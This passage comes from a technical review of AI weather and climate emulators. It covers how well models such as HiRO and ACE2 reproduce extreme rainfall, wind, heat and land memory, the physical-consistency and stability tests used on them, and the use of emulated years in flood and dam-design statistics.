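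A single network covering the whole noise range still failed to generate the strongest winds. The researchers therefore trained one network for noise levels (σ) above 200 and another for those below. They chose 200 because it would have been a suitable starting noise level for wind and pressure alone.

They also changed two weights in the low-noise network. In a severe storm, rainfall can lie ten times as many standard deviations from normal as wind does, and squaring makes its errors count up to a hundred times as much. The researchers multiplied the rainfall term by 0.2 to stop it from dominating. The other change concerns the weight on each noise level:

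λ(σ) = [(σ² + 1)/σ²]ᵃ

Lowering a from 1 to 0.75 cuts the weight at σ = 0.05 from about 400 to 90, but the weight at σ = 1 falls only from 2 to 1.7. This moves the emphasis from the finest texture to larger features and extreme values.

The second network and the new weights together greatly improved the tails of wind and pressure and slightly improved the tail of rainfall. The researchers didn't test the two changes separately, so one could account for more of the gain than the other. The final system is also larger, with 78 million parameters compared with 30 million in version 1.

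The last change was to sample tropical regions eight times as often, because cyclones are rare in the training data. This made the rain and wind of tropical cyclones more extreme, as they should be. HiRO doesn't receive latitude as an input, so heavy tropical sampling could make similar-looking storms elsewhere too much like tropical ones. Kwa and colleagues report no significant harm outside the tropics.

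### One value in a million

With all these changes, HiRO came within 3% of the parent's 99.9999th percentile for every variable in 2023. By the fifth-power rule, a 3% error in the size of extreme rainfall corresponds to an error of roughly 15% in its frequency, which is a large improvement on version 1.

One value in a million exceeds the 99.9999th percentile. The fine grid has 5,760 × 11,520 cells and a year has 1,460 six-hour steps, so a year of global maps contains about 97 billion values per variable. The comparison covers latitudes from 65°S to 65°N, which leaves about 70 billion values, about 70,000 of which exceed the percentile.

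Each cell has 1,460 values a year, so a one-in-a-million value would occur in each about once in 685 years if every place had the same climate. Because climates differ, such values recur much more often in seas with many cyclones and hardly ever in cold, dry regions. A match at this percentile is therefore weak evidence about the 1-in-685-year storm in Switzerland.

The 70,000 values also come from far fewer storms. If the most extreme winds of a strong cyclone fill 500 cells and last two days, one cyclone supplies 4,000 values, and 18 cyclones supply all 70,000. If small rainstorms each fill 20 cells for a single time step, it takes 3,500 of them to supply as many. Chance would change the number of values from year to year by about 0.4% if the values were independent, about 2% if they came from 3,500 storms, and about 24% if they came from 18 cyclones. The evidence for extreme rain is therefore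 probably broader than that for extreme wind, although both percentiles look equally precise.

The held-out year was not entirely untouched either. Perkins and colleagues chose among saved versions of their network by comparing each version's rainfall tail with 76 maps from 2023. Kwa and colleagues chose theirs with a more general score, but they show the benefit of their design changes on the same year they use for the final result. A second unseen year would be a cleaner test, but it would take another week of supercomputer time.

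### The parent's coarse maps and the emulator's own

The 3% figure comes from a test the researchers call "perfect prediction". They average X-SHiELD's fine maps to 100 km, use HiRO to sharpen them again, and compare the result with the originals. Both sets of maps contain the same storms, so differences in the number of storms largely cancel. This makes the comparison a sensitive test of the downscaling step, but it does not test whether ACE2S produces the right storms.

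In the second test, HiRO sharpens the output of a free-running ACE2S simulation, as it would when producing synthetic data. In version 1, switching to this input lowered the 99.9999th percentile of rainfall only from 78% of the parent's value to 73%, so most of the shortfall came from HiRO. In version 2, the free-running distributions follow the parent's to about the same percentile, with slightly too few winds of 35–80 m/s and too few pressures below 925 hPa. The paper's key points refer to ten-year climatologies, but these histograms cover only 2023. The emulator generates its own storms for that year rather than reproducing the parent's, so a close match partly depends on chance.

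Kwa and colleagues compared tropical cyclones over ten years, nine of which were also training years. ACE2S produced 281 weak storms, compared with 365 in the parent model, and 409 strong ones, compared with 388. If storms occur independently, chance could explain the surplus of strong storms but not the deficit of weak ones.

Running both tests helps trace an error to its source. At Senj, a Croatian town known for violent winds off the mountains, HiRO's winds from the main directions were about 15% too weak in both tests, so the error comes from the downscaling. It isn't visible in the global histogram, which pools all places and times, so winds that are too weak in one place can offset winds that are too strong in another.

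### The right total from the wrong days

Errors can also cancel between weather situations. The overall chance of an extreme is

P(extreme) = Σ P(situation) × P(extreme | situation)

Suppose half of all days are unsettled and half are calm, and that extreme rain falls on 2 in 10,000 unsettled days and never on calm ones. An emulator that produces extreme rain on 1 in 10,000 days of either kind gets the overall frequency right. A downstream model trained on its output would learn how common extreme rain is, but not that it falls only on unsettled days.

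In *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches*, Legasa, Doury and colleagues (2026) tested emulators for this kind of error, including two diffusion models of quite different designs. The emulators imitated a regional climate model with 12.5 km cells covering most of mainland France and part of Spain. They took that model's large-scale weather, averaged to about 150 km, and generated daily rainfall. The researchers trained the emulators on a high-emissions simulation of 1951–2100 and tested them on a moderate-emissions simulation of 2005–2100.

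Both diffusion models did well on long-term statistics. Their maps had realistic detail at every scale, and their rainfall averaged over the whole region stayed within 1 mm of the parent's up to the 99.9th percentile of wet days. The group then generated 1,000 versions of each of eight chosen days. For the day with the highest rainfall at any one cell, 268.5 mm, all 1,000 versions from both models were too dry near the centre of the storm. After averaging over blocks of three by three cells, the largest gap between the parent and the wettest version was 51 mm for one model and 55 mm for the other. A network that makes only one prediction missed by up to 149 mm.

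A simpler emulator, which drew the rainfall in each cell independently from a fitted distribution, had the opposite fault. Its range covered the eight days best in individual cells, but its maps were speckled, unlike real rain, and it underestimated heavy rainfall over the region as a whole.

Legasa and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are not yet reliable for the most severe local rainfall. The wettest day is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they chose that day for its extreme rainfall. Even with a perfect emulator, the parent's value would exceed all 1,000 versions up to once in 1,000 cases, or as many as 140,000 times among the roughly 144 million daily values in the test period. The highest value of the century would very likely be one of those cases. A fairer check would cover every day, using the 50 versions of the whole period that the group had already generated.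 The parent should exceed all 50 in no more than about 2% of cases.

One miss is harder to explain this way. On a July day that an earlier study had picked arbitrarily, none of the 1,000 versions from one diffusion model reproduced an area of rain in the south, though the other model did reproduce it.

Kwa and colleagues used HiRO to generate eight versions of each of the 72 tropical cyclones in the parent model's simulation of 2023. They compared the storms' kinetic energy with the parent's, counting only a layer of air one metre deep where the wind reached 18 m/s. The typical error was 0.7 terajoules, and agreement was close even for the strongest storms. HiRO was much less accurate for the highest wind in any single cell, which it usually underestimated in storms where the parent's highest wind exceeded about 40 m/s.

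This low bias may also come partly from selecting storms by how strong they turned out to be. A 100 km map doesn't determine a storm's peak wind, so even a perfect generator would, on average, produce peaks that are too weak for the storms that turned out strongest. Grouping storms by their coarse wind instead would show whether HiRO's peaks are really too low.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Another proposed remedy is to replace the normally distributed noise with heavy-tailed noise. *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation* (2025) does this in one of its rainfall models. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) examine whether this works in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*.

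Their theory compares two sources of error. The first arises because generation starts from pure noise, while even the noisiest training examples contain a faint trace of the data. With Gaussian noise, which HiRO uses, this error shrinks only in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the highest noise level, which is another reason to start from a high level. In the heavy-tailed method they analysed, it falls exponentially with the number of steps. The second source is error in the learned steps, which adds up in proportion to the number of steps. With limited training data, this accumulation can outweigh the reduction in the first error.

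The experiments used artificial heavy-tailed data, hourly rainfall at 150 US cities, and wildfire sizes. To measure the tail, Cherkaoui and colleagues counted how often the real and the generated values of each variable exceeded a high threshold, and averaged

|ln(generated frequency / real frequency)|

A score of 0 is perfect, and 0.69 means that the frequencies typically differ by a factor of two.

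As a control, they also set every parameter of the network to zero and generated data with the noise and the sampling procedure alone, so that nothing in the output came from training. On the artificial data, one trained heavy-tailed model scored almost the same as its untrained control, so its tail came mostly from the noise the designers had chosen. A separate measure of the whole distribution showed that the untrained controls had missed the structure of the data.

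On rainfall in eastern US cities, training clearly improved the tail of a second heavy-tailed model, and both heavy-tailed models learned the distribution of wildfire sizes, which involves only one variable. But models with normal noise were competitive throughout and often better. The rainfall test stopped at the 99.9th percentile, and each model had only one final training run, so the ranking of methods is less certain than the warning about tail scores.

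That warning applies to any comparison that treats each variable or cell separately. Shuffling each city's hourly rainfall separately would destroy every storm without changing the tail score. HiRO's histograms have the same weakness, but the researchers' separate checks of storm structure partly make up for it.

### Outside the comparison with X-SHiELD

HiRO generates each six-hour map independently, so a hurricane's peak wind and central pressure jump from one map to the next. The histogram doesn't show these jumps because it doesn't depend on the order of the maps. Order matters for floods, because the daily total depends on whether heavy rain stays in one place. If the random part of the rainfall has the same spread in each of four maps, the spread of its daily total is twice as large when it persists through all four as when the maps are independent. HiRO's daily extremes at a single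 place could therefore be too mild even if its six-hour extremes are right.

The parent model, X-SHiELD, also has only a ten-year record, which is too short to confirm a local return period of 1,000 years, however many years the emulator generates. The emulator is also limited to the climate of those ten years. Kwa and colleagues say it can't yet generate data for a warmer world or data consistent with ERA5.

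Agreement with X-SHiELD can't reveal errors inherited from it. X-SHiELD's 3 km grid should make heavy rain more realistic, because it simulates the air motions in large storms directly instead of using approximate formulas. Its developers adjusted it to improve its tropical cyclones, so comparing it with the observed number of cyclones would not be a fully independent test.

Lima, Koukoula and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, checked another diffusion model against measured rainfall. They used it and a conventional regional weather model to downscale ECMWF forecasts of two extreme Swiss storms, issued up to three weeks ahead, and compared the results with a 1 km dataset that combines radar and rain gauges. Both models improved on the original forecasts. The regional model did better for the June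 2018 storm, which set the national record for rainfall in ten minutes, and the diffusion model did better for the June 2021 storm.

The diffusion model had been trained on other summer days from the same radar and gauge dataset, so any systematic error in those measurements would make its output look more accurate than it was. Such a test can show whether a generator produces realistic rain from a given forecast, but not how often such storms should occur, because the two storms were chosen for their severity.

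## Missing soil moisture and tests of physical consistency

A wet spring can make a summer heat wave milder. Rain that soaked into the soil in May evaporates in June and cools the air, while over dry soil more of the sun's energy heats the air directly. The histograms used to compare HiRO with X-SHiELD can't show whether an emulator reproduces this link, and most emulators don't include soil moisture as a variable.

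In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (November 2026), the climate scientist Gan Zhang measured what these emulators lose as a result. The study also distinguishes between inherited errors and errors the emulators introduce more carefully than most evaluations do.

### Emulators beside their parents

The study examines three versions of ACE2. ACE2-SHiELD and ACE2-ERA5 have the same network design and training objective, but the first was trained on output from SHiELD, a coarser model related to X-SHiELD, and the second on ERA5. ACE2S-SHiELD+ is a newer version that adds random variation and a constraint on total energy. For comparison, Gan Zhang included CAM6, an unrelated physical model from NCAR, and NeuralGCM, the hybrid of physics and neural networks, which was trained mostly on ERA5. The AI models simulated past decades using sea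 temperatures from an existing set of CAM6 runs, and Zhang then applied the same calculations to every dataset.

An error here is a departure from ERA5. A model inherits an error if its parent has the same one, and creates it otherwise. ACE2-SHiELD and ACE2-ERA5 have the same design but different parents, so comparing them shows which errors follow the training data. Comparing ACE2-ERA5 with NeuralGCM, which has the same parent, shows which errors depend on the design. The difference between two SHiELD runs shows how far apart two simulations of the same climate can be by chance.

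This scheme has a blind spot. ERA5 is both a parent and the reference, so no error in ACE2-ERA5 can ever count as inherited.

In the table, the hot tail is the 99th percentile of daily departures from normal temperature over land. A typical place exceeds it on about one day each summer. The cold tail is the winter equivalent. The last column gives the correlation between a summer day's evaporation and the rain that fell two to four weeks earlier.

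| Model | Parent | Summer hot tail v. ERA5 | Winter cold tail v. ERA5 | Rain–evaporation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | – | – | – | 0.043 |
| SHiELD | – | +13% | −18% | 0.078 |
| ACE2-SHiELD | SHiELD | +9% | −17% | 0.018 |
| ACE2S-SHiELD+ | SHiELD | +10% | −21% | 0.013 |
| ACE2-ERA5 | ERA5 | +1.5% | +4% | 0.009 |
| CAM6 | – | +2.5% | −7% | 0.043 |
| NeuralGCM | ERA5 | – | – | 0.008 |

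SHiELD's summer hot tail is 13% too wide and its winter cold tail is 18% too narrow, and both of its emulators have nearly the same faults. Over the whole year the two errors largely cancel, leaving a standard deviation only 4% too small, so neither error would be visible in a histogram of all seasons.

The emulators also reproduced SHiELD's surplus of hot days relative to ERA5. From 2001 to 2010, years excluded from the training of both ACE2-SHiELD and ACE2-ERA5, SHiELD had 1.2 times as many land days as ERA5 with an average temperature above 25 °C, and 3.2 times as many above 35 °C. Each emulator's counts were within about 3% of those in the dataset it was trained on. Gan Zhang added ERA5's daily departures from normal to SHiELD's average climate, which reproduced 88–109% of the surplus. Adding SHiELD's departures to ERA5's average climate reproduced at most 14%. The surplus therefore comes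 mainly from an error in SHiELD's average climate over hot land, which is much easier to correct than an error in the shape of the distribution's tail.

The shape of the distribution also shows signs of a created error. Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and higher when rare, large departures account for more of the variability. In summer it was 0.51 in ACE2-SHiELD compared with 0.38 in SHiELD, and 0.21 in ACE2-ERA5 compared with 0.13 in ERA5. Such differences matter most at long return periods, which the study doesn't examine.

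### The lost memory of rain

Climate scientists measure the memory of land temperature by its autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's departure from normal and the departure a given number of days later. In summer, this autocorrelation fell below 0.1 within 8 days in the ACE2 emulators, compared with 12 days in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5. Over northern land outside the tropics, the emulators had only 28–55% as much memory at 20–30 days as the data they were trained on.

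The emulators created this error, because CAM6 used the same sea temperatures and showed no significant loss in summer. Faulty weather patterns don't explain it, because at five days the emulators kept 92–101% of their parents' persistence in summer pressure patterns but only 77–85% in land temperature.

Comparing emulators with observations alone can miss errors that offset each other. Over northern land in winter, SHiELD's memory is about 2.5 times ERA5's. Its emulators kept about 40% of that memory, which put them within 6% of ERA5. An evaluator who compared them only with ERA5 would have found almost nothing wrong, although they had inherited one large error from SHiELD and introduced another that offset it.

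The ACE2 emulators did worst at reproducing the link between past rain and later evaporation, keeping only 17–23% of their parent models' summer correlation. The correlations are small even in the parent models, because one day's rain is a poor measure of how wet the soil is. Adding up the rain over 14–30 days more than doubled them, but the emulators still kept only 14–19% of the parent models' values.

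To locate this memory in the parents, Gan Zhang used partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that a third variable explains. With E for evaporation, P for past rain and S for one measure of soil moisture, it is

(r_EP − r_ES × r_PS) / √[(1 − r_ES²)(1 − r_PS²)]

If rain affects later evaporation only through the soil, r_EP equals r_ES × r_PS, and no correlation remains after accounting for soil moisture. Accounting for moisture in four soil layers removed 92–93% of the summer correlation. Accounting for total soil water removed only 30–46%, because the total combines shallow layers that dry quickly with deep ones that dry slowly. Accounting for land surface temperature, the only land variable in ACE2, removed none. Adding a single soil-water variable to an emulator would therefore restore only part of the memory.

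These figures describe the parents better than they describe the Earth. Both parents use land models that calculate evaporation from soil moisture, so evaporation's strong dependence on soil moisture is partly built in. ERA5's evaporation is also model output.

NeuralGCM also lacks a land model, yet it retained about 97% of ERA5's summer temperature memory on a measure that compares land with ocean, while ACE2-ERA5 retained 54%. The difference disappeared when the warming trend was treated differently, and Gan Zhang calls it "likely but not established". NeuralGCM retained only 19% of the link between rain and evaporation, though the exact share is uncertain because the model learned rainfall from satellite data and its evaporation is calculated as the remainder of the water budget. In a check based on humidity, it retained 50% and ACE2-ERA5 retained 38%. Realistic temperature persistence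 therefore does not prove that a model links soil and air realistically.

The result for DLESyM, which produced the 11,000 years of training data described earlier, is unknown. In the available runs it seemed to have no deficit, but its sea temperatures extended over neighbouring land and partly determined the land temperature. Gan Zhang excluded DLESyM for that reason, after seeing the result.

### What a drought model could learn

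Gan Zhang did not train a downstream model, so the effect on one is an inference. A model trained on ACE2 output to predict July heat from the dryness of the preceding months would have to estimate dryness from past rain, because the data contain no soil moisture. If dry spells in ACE2 do little to warm the following weeks, the model would learn that dryness has little effect on heat.

The table uses invented correlations to show how large the effect could be. June dryness and July heat each follow a normal distribution, and a "1-in-100" value occurs in one summer out of 100.

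| Correlation of dryness and heat | Chance of 1-in-100 heat after a June two standard deviations drier than normal | 1-in-100 dryness and 1-in-100 heat coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3% | about once in 800 summers |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | about once in 5,000 summers |
| 0 | 1% | once in 10,000 summers |

The histograms of dryness and of heat are identical in all three rows, so no check of either variable's percentiles would detect a difference.

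The real loss may be smaller than the drop from 0.5 to 0.1. The emulators kept about a fifth of the link between rain and evaporation, but nobody has measured how much they kept of the link between dryness and heat. They may have kept more of that link, because persistent high pressure brings both drought and heat, and the emulators reproduce pressure patterns well. Fine-tuning on real weather could also restore much of the average link, but it would help less with the worst droughts, as with other rare events.

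*Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX* (2026), a review of regional climate modelling, also warns that models without memory may do poorly on persistent heat waves and on droughts that dry soil makes worse.

### Conservation of mass, water and energy

A model can obey conservation laws without tracking how much water past rain has left in the soil. ACE2-SHiELD and ACE2-ERA5 apply corrections that conserve dry air and balance the atmosphere's water budget, and ACE2S-SHiELD+ also constrains total energy. The water budget requires the vapour in the air to change by the difference between evaporation and rainfall. The soil isn't part of this budget, so a model can satisfy it even if the soil doesn't contain the water that evaporates.

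Conservation tests check for gradual, unphysical changes in global totals such as the mass of dry air. In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) applied them to ten-day forecasts for every day of 2020. Surface pressure divided by gravity gives the mass of air above each square metre, and subtracting the water vapour leaves the dry air, whose global total should stay constant. Total water and energy can change naturally, so the researchers compared the forecasts' trends in both with those in ERA5.

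Over ten days, the atmosphere in Pangu-Weather's forecasts lost 0.27% of its water a day relative to ERA5, while GraphCast's gained 0.18%. Pangu-Weather's loss does little harm to a ten-day forecast, but at that rate the atmosphere would lose more than 60% of its water in a year. ECMWF's physical forecast also drifted slightly, losing 0.10% a day.

NeuralGCM had almost no drift, but its result for dry air is close to a circular check because the group took NeuralGCM's surface pressure from ERA5, and surface pressure determines nearly all of the dry mass.

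Global totals also cannot reveal a surplus in one region that offsets a deficit in another. Kasteleyn and colleagues could not test the water cycle itself, because the forecast archive lacked rainfall and evaporation data for some models.

### Wind, pressure and fine detail

Balance tests check whether variables fit together. Well above the ground and away from the equator, the force from pressure differences nearly cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation. The wind is then close to the geostrophic wind, whose eastward and northward components are

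u = −(1/f) ∂Φ/∂y and v = (1/f) ∂Φ/∂x

Here Φ is the height of a pressure surface multiplied by gravity, x and y are distances east and north, and f measures the local effect of the Earth's rotation. Real winds depart from this balance, notably in storms, so a good model should match the imbalance in ERA5 instead of reducing it to zero. In FuXi's forecasts, the excess imbalance grew from 5 m/s after 12 hours to 29 m/s after ten days, so the winds no longer fitted the pressure field.

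A model can also be too well balanced. Kasteleyn and colleagues tested hydrostatic balance, the relation between the thickness of a layer of air and its temperature, and found that the AI models' imbalance fell below ERA5's as their forecasts became smoother. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) reports a similar effect for geostrophic balance. Three AI models were closer to balance than ERA5 at most heights, but most of the difference disappeared when ERA5 was smoothed to each model's real level of detail.

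Researchers can measure that level of detail by dividing the wind's energy among waves of different lengths. Kasteleyn and colleagues defined a model's effective resolution as the wavelength below which it keeps less than half of ERA5's energy. GraphCast's effective resolution worsened from 320 km after 12 hours to about 1,130 km after ten days, while NeuralGCM's stayed at 315 km. Most models trained on squared error lose energy this way, according to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), but FourCastNet 3, trained on the continuous ranked probability score, gains it.

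An energy spectrum contains no information about where the waves are, so shifting each wave sideways at random would destroy every storm on the map without changing the spectrum.

*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the structure of individual extremes by applying 25 physical measures to forecasts of 820 heat waves, cold spells, rainstorms and cyclones. For a cyclone, these include the winds around the centre, the outflow at upper levels and the warmth of the core. Each measure's error E is converted to a score of 100 × exp[−(E/S)²], where S is a fixed scale for that measure.

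Ordinary error measures and physics scores usually rank forecasting systems similarly. Across seven systems, the rank correlation between them was 0.89, falling to 0.70 for cyclones. But for Cyclone Meari, the forecasts of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary error measures and by 9.5 points out of 100 on their physics scores. For rainstorms, GraphCast best matched the amount of water vapour, while another AI model, FengWu, best matched its transport towards the storm.

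ERA5 was again the reference, and Wang and colleagues say that the scores measure agreement with its structures, not accuracy against real storm intensity.

Such scores also need a real event to compare with each forecast, but the events in a free-running emulator don't correspond to particular real ones. Gan Zhang instead averaged the pressure maps of the 14 or 15 most severe heat waves or cold spells in each region. ACE2S-SHiELD+'s averaged maps had correlations of 0.41–0.87 with SHiELD's, compared with 0.57–0.92 between SHiELD's own two runs. The lowest correlation was for East Asian heat waves, but with so few events its margin of error ran from −0.09 to 0.74, so the emulator could have a serious fault there that went undetected.

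### Stability over long runs

An emulator that produces synthetic years has to run far longer than these ten-day forecasts. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, ran eight models for two years each and recorded three kinds of failure: values that grow without limit, loss of the normal seasons, and too much energy in waves shorter than 400 km. The table gives the day each failure appeared in air temperature near the ground.

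| Model | Unlimited growth | Loss of seasons | Excess fine-scale energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none | none | none |
| SFNO | none | none | none |
| DLESyM | none | none | none |
| Pangu-Weather | none | 126 | none |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

One variable can fail long before another. At a height of about 5.5 km, AIFS's pressure field began to grow without limit on day 21, and DLESyM's had excess fine-scale energy by day 14. The tests also missed some faults, such as small artefacts in GraphCast's winds that covered too little of the globe to change the energy spectrum.

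Stability didn't guarantee realistic extremes. Lehmann and colleagues ran the three most stable models for ten years and compared the first four years with ERA5 in five regions. Hot extremes were too mild in Aurora and DLESyM, while SFNO's were too mild in the southern regions and too hot in the northern ones. None of the models consistently matched the frequency of extremes in ERA5, even though "extreme" here meant only the outer 10% of the distribution.

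The way these models stay stable may contribute to the problem. Aurora settled into realistic weather even when it started from a picture of a cat. Given January weather labelled with a June date, it moved to June conditions within days. Aurora evidently pulls any unusual state towards normal weather for the date. This prevents long runs from breaking down, but it could also weaken real extremes, which are unusual too. The experiments did not test that possibility.

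### Response to changed conditions

To produce synthetic data for a warmer climate, the emulator must also respond correctly when external influences such as greenhouse gases change. Beucler and colleagues propose that developers make these influences separate inputs, so that users can change one while holding the others fixed, and test the model outside the conditions it was trained on.

We have no observations of future warming to test models against. *AIMIP Phase 1* compared eight AI models' simulations of the atmosphere over seas 2 °C and 4 °C warmer than observed, and the results diverged. Physical climate models suggest which results are plausible but can't establish which are correct.

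Simulations of past climates allow a more controlled test. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean emulator on a physical model's simulation of the pre-industrial climate. They then gave it the winds, surface heating and sunlight from the same model's simulation of 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was different. The seasons and wind patterns changed, but at most 0.01% of ocean temperatures and salinities in any region fell outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a standard simulation of doubled carbon dioxide. If the emulator failed, poor physics would therefore be a more likely cause than unfamiliar values.

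In the upper 500 m of the Pacific, the emulator reproduced the pattern of seasonal change with a correlation of 0.87, but at only two-thirds of the true strength. A network given only the surface conditions, without the state of the ocean, reached 0.27, so the emulator had learned something about how the ocean works. Between 200 m and 1,000 m, however, the emulator's map of long-term temperature change had a correlation of 0.01 with the true map.

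Subel and Zanna also compared saved versions of their emulators from different stages of training. A lower error in the training climate did not reliably mean a better response. The rank correlation between error and response skill, which would be strongly negative if it did, ranged across four training runs from +0.1 to +0.9 in the Pacific and from −0.5 to +0.7 in the Atlantic. In two of the runs, further training reduced the correlation with the true Pacific response from roughly 0.4–0.7 to averages of 0.21 and 0.12. Developers commonly choose the version with the lowest error, which could be one that responds badly. For their headline results on the pre-industrial emulator, Subel and Zanna used an earlier version, which they chose after seeing this decline in the test itself, so those results may somewhat overstate the emulator's skill.

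*Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (Falasca, 2026) examines why an emulator that reproduces a system's ordinary statistics can still get its response to disturbances wrong. Falasca trained neural networks on very long simulations of a simple artificial system. A network given every variable reproduced both the system's normal behaviour and its response to disturbances. When some variables were hidden, success depended on which ones remained and on how the network represented the effects of the missing ones. Soil moisture is one such hidden variable for ACE2.

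Falasca recommends testing emulators with small, sudden disturbances. The response of variable k to a disturbance of variable j is

R(t) = average change in k after time t / initial change in j

averaged over many runs, in the limit of a very small disturbance. Repeating the calculation for the variance of k can reveal errors that the average hides, which matters for extremes because they depend strongly on the variance. For heat waves, a researcher could remove a month's rain from both the emulator and its parent, then compare the temperatures of the following weeks.

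### Constraints and later checks

A hard constraint is a physical law that the model's design forces all its output to obey. A later check can only find faults in finished data, and discarding the faulty samples changes how often each kind of weather appears. For example, real storms depart from geostrophic balance, so a filter that rejected unbalanced states would tend to remove the extremes that users want.

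Constraints also have drawbacks. NeuralGCM takes about six times as much computation to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather, according to Kasteleyn and colleagues. Its built-in physics doesn't guarantee stability either. Lehmann and colleagues note that only 22 of 37 starting states gave stable 40-year runs in its developers' tests. A milder approach is to encourage physical consistency during training. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) compares two ways to do this and finds steadier geostrophic balance when the constraint acts on the network's compressed representation of the weather instead of on the maps themselves.

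Once developers build a law into a model, passing a test of that law provides no further evidence that the model is realistic. ACE2S-SHiELD+ would pass a test of total energy even if its droughts were unrealistic. It therefore makes sense to build in exact laws, such as the conservation of dry air, and to keep relationships such as land memory and the response to disturbances out of training so they can serve as tests.

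Constraining the atmosphere alone cannot restore a model's memory of rain, because the model needs somewhere to store the water. *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX* reports that some neural weather models now include land that affects the air and responds to it. Gan Zhang suggests testing next whether adding soil moisture to the emulators restores their memory.

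## Dam design and flood risk without a long reference

Dam engineers and flood insurers need to know how often a given storm should occur. Tests of balance and conservation can't show this because they only detect physically impossible storms, and no equivalent of the 92,000-year PlaSim simulation exists to check the frequency against. Researchers have nevertheless begun to try emulated weather for dam design and flood insurance.

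### Rainfall for dams and nuclear plants

For more than 75 years, US engineers have designed dams and nuclear plants to withstand the flood from the "probable maximum precipitation", traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible at a place. More than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people rely on this standard, according to *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a National Academies report for NOAA, the US weather agency.

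Engineers estimate maximum rainfall by taking the worst storms in a historical catalogue, moving them to other places where they could plausibly have occurred, and increasing the rainfall to allow for moister air. Some key measurements are makeshift. The record of 780 mm in 4.5 hours at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942 comes from rain collected in a mason jar, and estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on how far experts think that storm could have moved. Real storms have exceeded some of the estimated maxima, and the method does not quantify statistical uncertainty.

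The committee found no compelling case that rainfall has an upper limit. It proposed redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any year. Rough assessments put that chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million for current estimates. The committee doubted that society would accept a chance of 1 in 10,000 for every dam, because roughly two dams would then fail each year.

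Rainfall observations go back about a century at best. A National Academies committee therefore recommended that NOAA eventually derive the extreme rainfall depths used in dam design from very large sets of physical simulations with kilometre-scale grids, which it expected to take 10 to 15 years. It also suggested using emulators to enlarge those sets.

### 10,560 emulated years

Less than two years later, Paciorek and Cooley tried the statistical part of the plan on the ERA5-trained version of ACE2. They started 12 runs from different dates in 2001 and repeated the sea temperatures and other external conditions of 2001–2022 forty times in each, producing 12 × 22 × 40 = 10,560 simulated years. Each run took about 36 hours on one graphics processor. They analysed daily rainfall and daily maximum temperature in every grid cell of the contiguous United States.

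ACE2's highest values generally exceeded the ERA5 maxima for 1940–2022, and they rose as the sample grew. ACE2 can therefore exceed the extremes in its training data, which FourCastNet failed to do with cyclones. But this is weak evidence that ACE2's extremes are the right size, because if a 10,560-year record and an 83-year record describe the same climate, the longer one will contain the overall maximum 99% of the time.

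### Annual maxima and high thresholds

The most common form of extreme value analysis takes the largest value M of each year and fits the generalized extreme value distribution:

P(M ≤ x) ≈ exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the curve's location, σ its scale and ξ its shape, and ξ has the same meaning for the tail as in the generalized Pareto distribution. Paciorek and Cooley compared this method with generalized Pareto fits to days above a threshold. They checked both against the emulated rain, in which a cell should exceed its 1,000-year depth about ten times and its 10,000-year depth about once.

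The fits to annual maxima severely overestimated extreme rain, especially in the wettest cells. Fits to the 499 wettest days or fewer closely matched the emulated values. Threshold fits that used as many days as there were years also did badly, while fits to the maxima of longer blocks, such as 10 or 20 years, did well, so the formula didn't cause the error.

A mixture of storm types can produce this kind of error. Suppose that ordinary storms bring 40–60 mm in most years and a hurricane brings 150–200 mm once in 20 years. A curve fitted to all the annual maxima has to cover both groups, so its tail looks heavy, and extrapolating it may give values far above 200 mm even if hurricanes there seldom exceed that. Fitting only the values above a threshold of 120 mm would leave only the hurricanes. Paciorek and Cooley found that analysing each season separately made little difference once the threshold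 was high enough, so they did not need to sort the storms by type.

A higher threshold reduces this bias but leaves fewer values, which makes the fit noisier. When the shape parameter ξ is near zero, its standard error is about 1/√n, where n is the number of days above the threshold. The table applies this formula to three of the study's ten thresholds.

| Days above threshold in 10,560 years | Average interval between them | Standard error of ξ | Expected days in 83 years |
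|---|---|---|---|
| 3,857 | 3 years | 0.016 | 30 |
| 499 | 21 years | 0.045 | 4 |
| 39 | 271 years | 0.16 | 0.3 |

The estimates had largely settled by the 499-day threshold, which would leave only about four days in the real record. The emulator's long output therefore allows thresholds that the theory requires but observations can't support. The choice hardly mattered for temperature, and annual maxima worked about as well as any threshold.

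### Why 56% of the shapes were negative

With 499 days per cell, 56% of the shape estimates were negative, which implies an upper limit on rainfall. Earlier studies had usually found positive estimates. The new result could reflect real rainfall, the higher threshold or a fault in the emulator.

Some of the negative values are probably noise. If the true shape were zero everywhere, about half the estimates would be negative by chance, and an estimate of −0.05 is only about one standard error from zero. So the 56% is better evidence that typical shapes in ACE2 are close to zero than that rainfall has an upper limit in 56% of the country.

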